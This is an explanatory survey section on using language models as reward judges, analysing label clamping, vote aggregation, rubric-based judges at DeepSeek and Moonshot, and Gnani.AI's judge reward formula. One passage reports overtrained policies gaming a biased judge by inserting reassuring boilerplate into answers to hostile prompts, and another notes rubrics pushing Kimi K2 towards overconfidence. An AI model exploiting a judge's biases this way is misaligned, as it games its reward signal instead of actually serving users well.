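When the judge answered without reasoning, soft labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and their calibration plot on a set of test questions supports that. As in the offline tests, reasoning before the verdict pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60%, the range used for the main results, helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

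It may seem odd that throwing away most of a probability's range should help. The usual loss for a soft label t and a score gap d between the two answers is

loss = −t · log σ(d) − (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − t, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = t, or equivalently when d = log(t/(1 − t)). The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with a drift penalty of β = 1.

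| Label for the preferred answer | Score gap with the lowest loss | Shift in the policy's odds between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 times |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 times |

Clamping labels to 40–60% turns both 0.65 and 0.99 into 0.6. But few labels were in the middle of the range after the judge had reasoned, so clamping lost little information. It preserves which response the judge preferred, but the scalar model learns a much smaller gap between the two responses' scores.

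Clamping does not help much with random errors, which partly cancel anyway. Suppose the judge is right about 75% of the pairs of some type, always with 99% confidence, and the scalar model can't tell which labels are wrong. The average label is then 0.745, almost the correct 0.75. Clamping lowers it to 0.55, which is too cautious.

Clamping does help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. If the judge always prefers an answer with a reassuring sentence, at 99% confidence, while people prefer it only 55% of the time, the gap should be 0.20 but is 4.60 without clamping. Clamping reduces it to 0.41. The overtrained policies in the paper are consistent with this, since they put boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to hostile prompts.

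Clamping may also have changed the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness. The scalar model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. Only the judge's labels were clamped, so harmlessness lost weight relative to helpfulness. A lower weight on harmlessness, or a stronger drift penalty, might have produced the same improvement.

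The paper tests neither, and it calls its comparison of label types qualitative and gives no scores for the separate versions. The judge also changed when reasoning was added, from a pretrained model to one already trained on human feedback. The pretrained model's good calibration therefore can't be assumed to hold for today's chat models, whose token probabilities were badly overconfident in the audits described earlier.

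Averaging the judge's probabilities over several chains of reasoning would have been the more direct fix. In a separate test, averaging over five chains made the judge slightly more accurate, but doing this for every harmlessness label would have taken more than 900,000 chains.

### DeepSeek's votes and rubrics

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used several generations of its own models as judges. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended questions repeatedly and combines the judgements by vote. Voting over six judgements raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on reasoning pairs and did not change on ordinary chat pairs.

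That is a small gain for six times as many calls. If each call independently had an 87% chance of being right, a majority vote of six would be right about 98% of the time, counting three-to-three splits as half right. So most of the errors must recur from call to call, and adding votes can't remove them.

Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-GRM, a dedicated judge from 2025, writes principles and critiques and votes over several samples. Voting makes its scores finer if it averages the samples' scores, but not if it takes the most common one.

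*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks a program can't check, the developers replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge guided by rubrics. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust and the method as needing only a small set of human annotations. Its description of the judge gives no rating scale, no rule for combining the criteria, and no figures for ties or calibration.

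Those figures would matter here because the judge changes along with the policy. In the self-judged tournament of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the judge left more pairs unresolved after training than before. DeepSeek-V4's judge, by contrast, has its own training signal, which might prevent such a decline, but only measurements during the run could show whether it does.

The released model also learned from these rewards only indirectly. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. In that last stage, the model writes an answer and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for every token, so there are no rewards that could tie. The previous pipeline used a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks instead, so even a clear improvement over the previous model couldn't be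 credited to the new judge.

### Kimi's comparisons

Kimi K2, released in 2025 by Moonshot, another Chinese developer, compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them against several sets of rubrics. Some describe general qualities, such as clarity and an objective tone. Others forbid particular tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question. For jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, a judge returns only success or failure.

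Moonshot's account of the method doesn't explain how a ranking becomes a number, although the training objective makes the choice important. For each answer, Kimi K2's training minimizes

(r − mean(r) − τ · log(π / π_old))²

where π_old is the policy that wrote the answers and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The term is zero when log(π/π_old) = (r − mean(r))/τ. There is no division by the standard deviation, so the spacing of the rewards affects the update. Take eight ranked answers and τ = 0.5 (an invented value). If the rewards run from 0 to 1, the objective asks for the best answer to gain on the worst by a factor of 7.4. If they run from 1 to 8, the factor is about 1.2 million.

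Moonshot updates the judge during training, using the policy's latest answers to problems that a program can check. In principle, this addresses the drift described in the previous section, but there are no published calibration figures for the judge.

Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Agnihotri and Kapoor describe its judge as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament of binary comparisons. They don't specify the tournament's format, which affects how many answers tie. If the judge compares every pair and is consistent, there are no ties. A knockout among eight answers needs only seven comparisons, but it eliminates four answers in the first round and two in the second. If the reward is the round reached, 7 of the 28 pairs tie.

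Moonshot's use of comparisons in both models suggests that its developers found them workable at scale. It doesn't show that they beat ratings.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also observe that the reports on DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 do not state whether the judges' scores are calibrated. They add that Kimi K2's developers name calibrated uncertainty as future work, but for the policy's answers, not the judge's scores. The developers warn that Kimi K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should because the rubrics penalize hedging and reward decisive recommendations.

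### A judge that scores and chooses

The most detailed recent account comes from Gnani.AI, a smaller Indian developer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages. The company used a judge only in an experimental branch, which it did not release.

The judge, built from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, reads two answers and reasons about them. It then gives each a helpfulness score and also has to rank one above the other. Raj and colleagues trained it with GRPO on labelled pairs. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the judge's own reward was

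4 if it ranks the right answer first − 1.2 · H₁.₅(ranking error) − 0.6 · (H₁(first score's error) + H₁(second score's error))

Each error is the distance between the judge's score and the label. H is the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for small errors and grows linearly beyond the threshold in the subscript. The developers call the two penalties "calibration", but these only pull the judge's scores towards the labelled scores, and the judge outputs no probabilities.

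In 78% of the groups, every sample from the judge ranked the same answer first. The 4-point bonus is then the same for the whole group and cancels out, so only the penalties provide a learning signal. For this reason, the developers did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

Suppose eight samples all give the correct ranking. Seven get one helpfulness score wrong by a point, which lowers their reward by 0.3 to 3.7. The eighth also gets the other score wrong by two points and receives 2.8. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the eighth sample's advantage is −0.79. If it had ranked the wrong answer first, its advantage would have been −3.2 or lower. Division would turn both into −2.65, so a misjudged score would be penalized as much as a wrong ranking.

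In another branch, the developers did divide, but they kept the divisor at 0.05 or higher. When half of a group scores 0.51 and the other half 0.50, this minimum makes the advantages about ±0.1 instead of ±1.

A further adjustment discouraged the judge from overusing some ranks. It reduced the share of rankings that would have to change for their distribution to match the labels' from about 33% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy. The finished judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Nobody has checked it against the preferences of people who speak the Indian languages.

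To train the policy, Raj and colleagues arranged 16 answers in a ring and had the judge compare each with its two neighbours. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs, and each answer appears once first and once second. If only wins count, the measure is coarse, because an answer can have only 0, 1 or 2. With a perfectly consistent judge and a random arrangement, about 30% of pairs would tie. A judge that always preferred the first answer would give every answer one win, so the group would be uniform. The developers report that no judged group was uniform, so the rewards probably also reflected the helpfulness scores or the separate terms for repetition, script and length.

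The trained policy gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. It lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that require copying a short answer out of a text, because it wrapped the answer in a sentence. These figures compare the policy before and after training. No run removed the judge's calibration penalties or restored the division, so the effect of either choice can't be isolated from these results.

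The developers tried a mixture in which the judge scored responses to 70% of the prompts and pass-or-fail checks scored the rest. The training algorithm discarded any group whose responses all received the same score, which removed 35–49% of the pass-or-fail groups and none of the judged ones. This shifted the mixture to about 80 to 20, and the developers stopped the run after 30 steps. They estimate that using only problems the policy solves some of the time would have made such discards more than ten times rarer.
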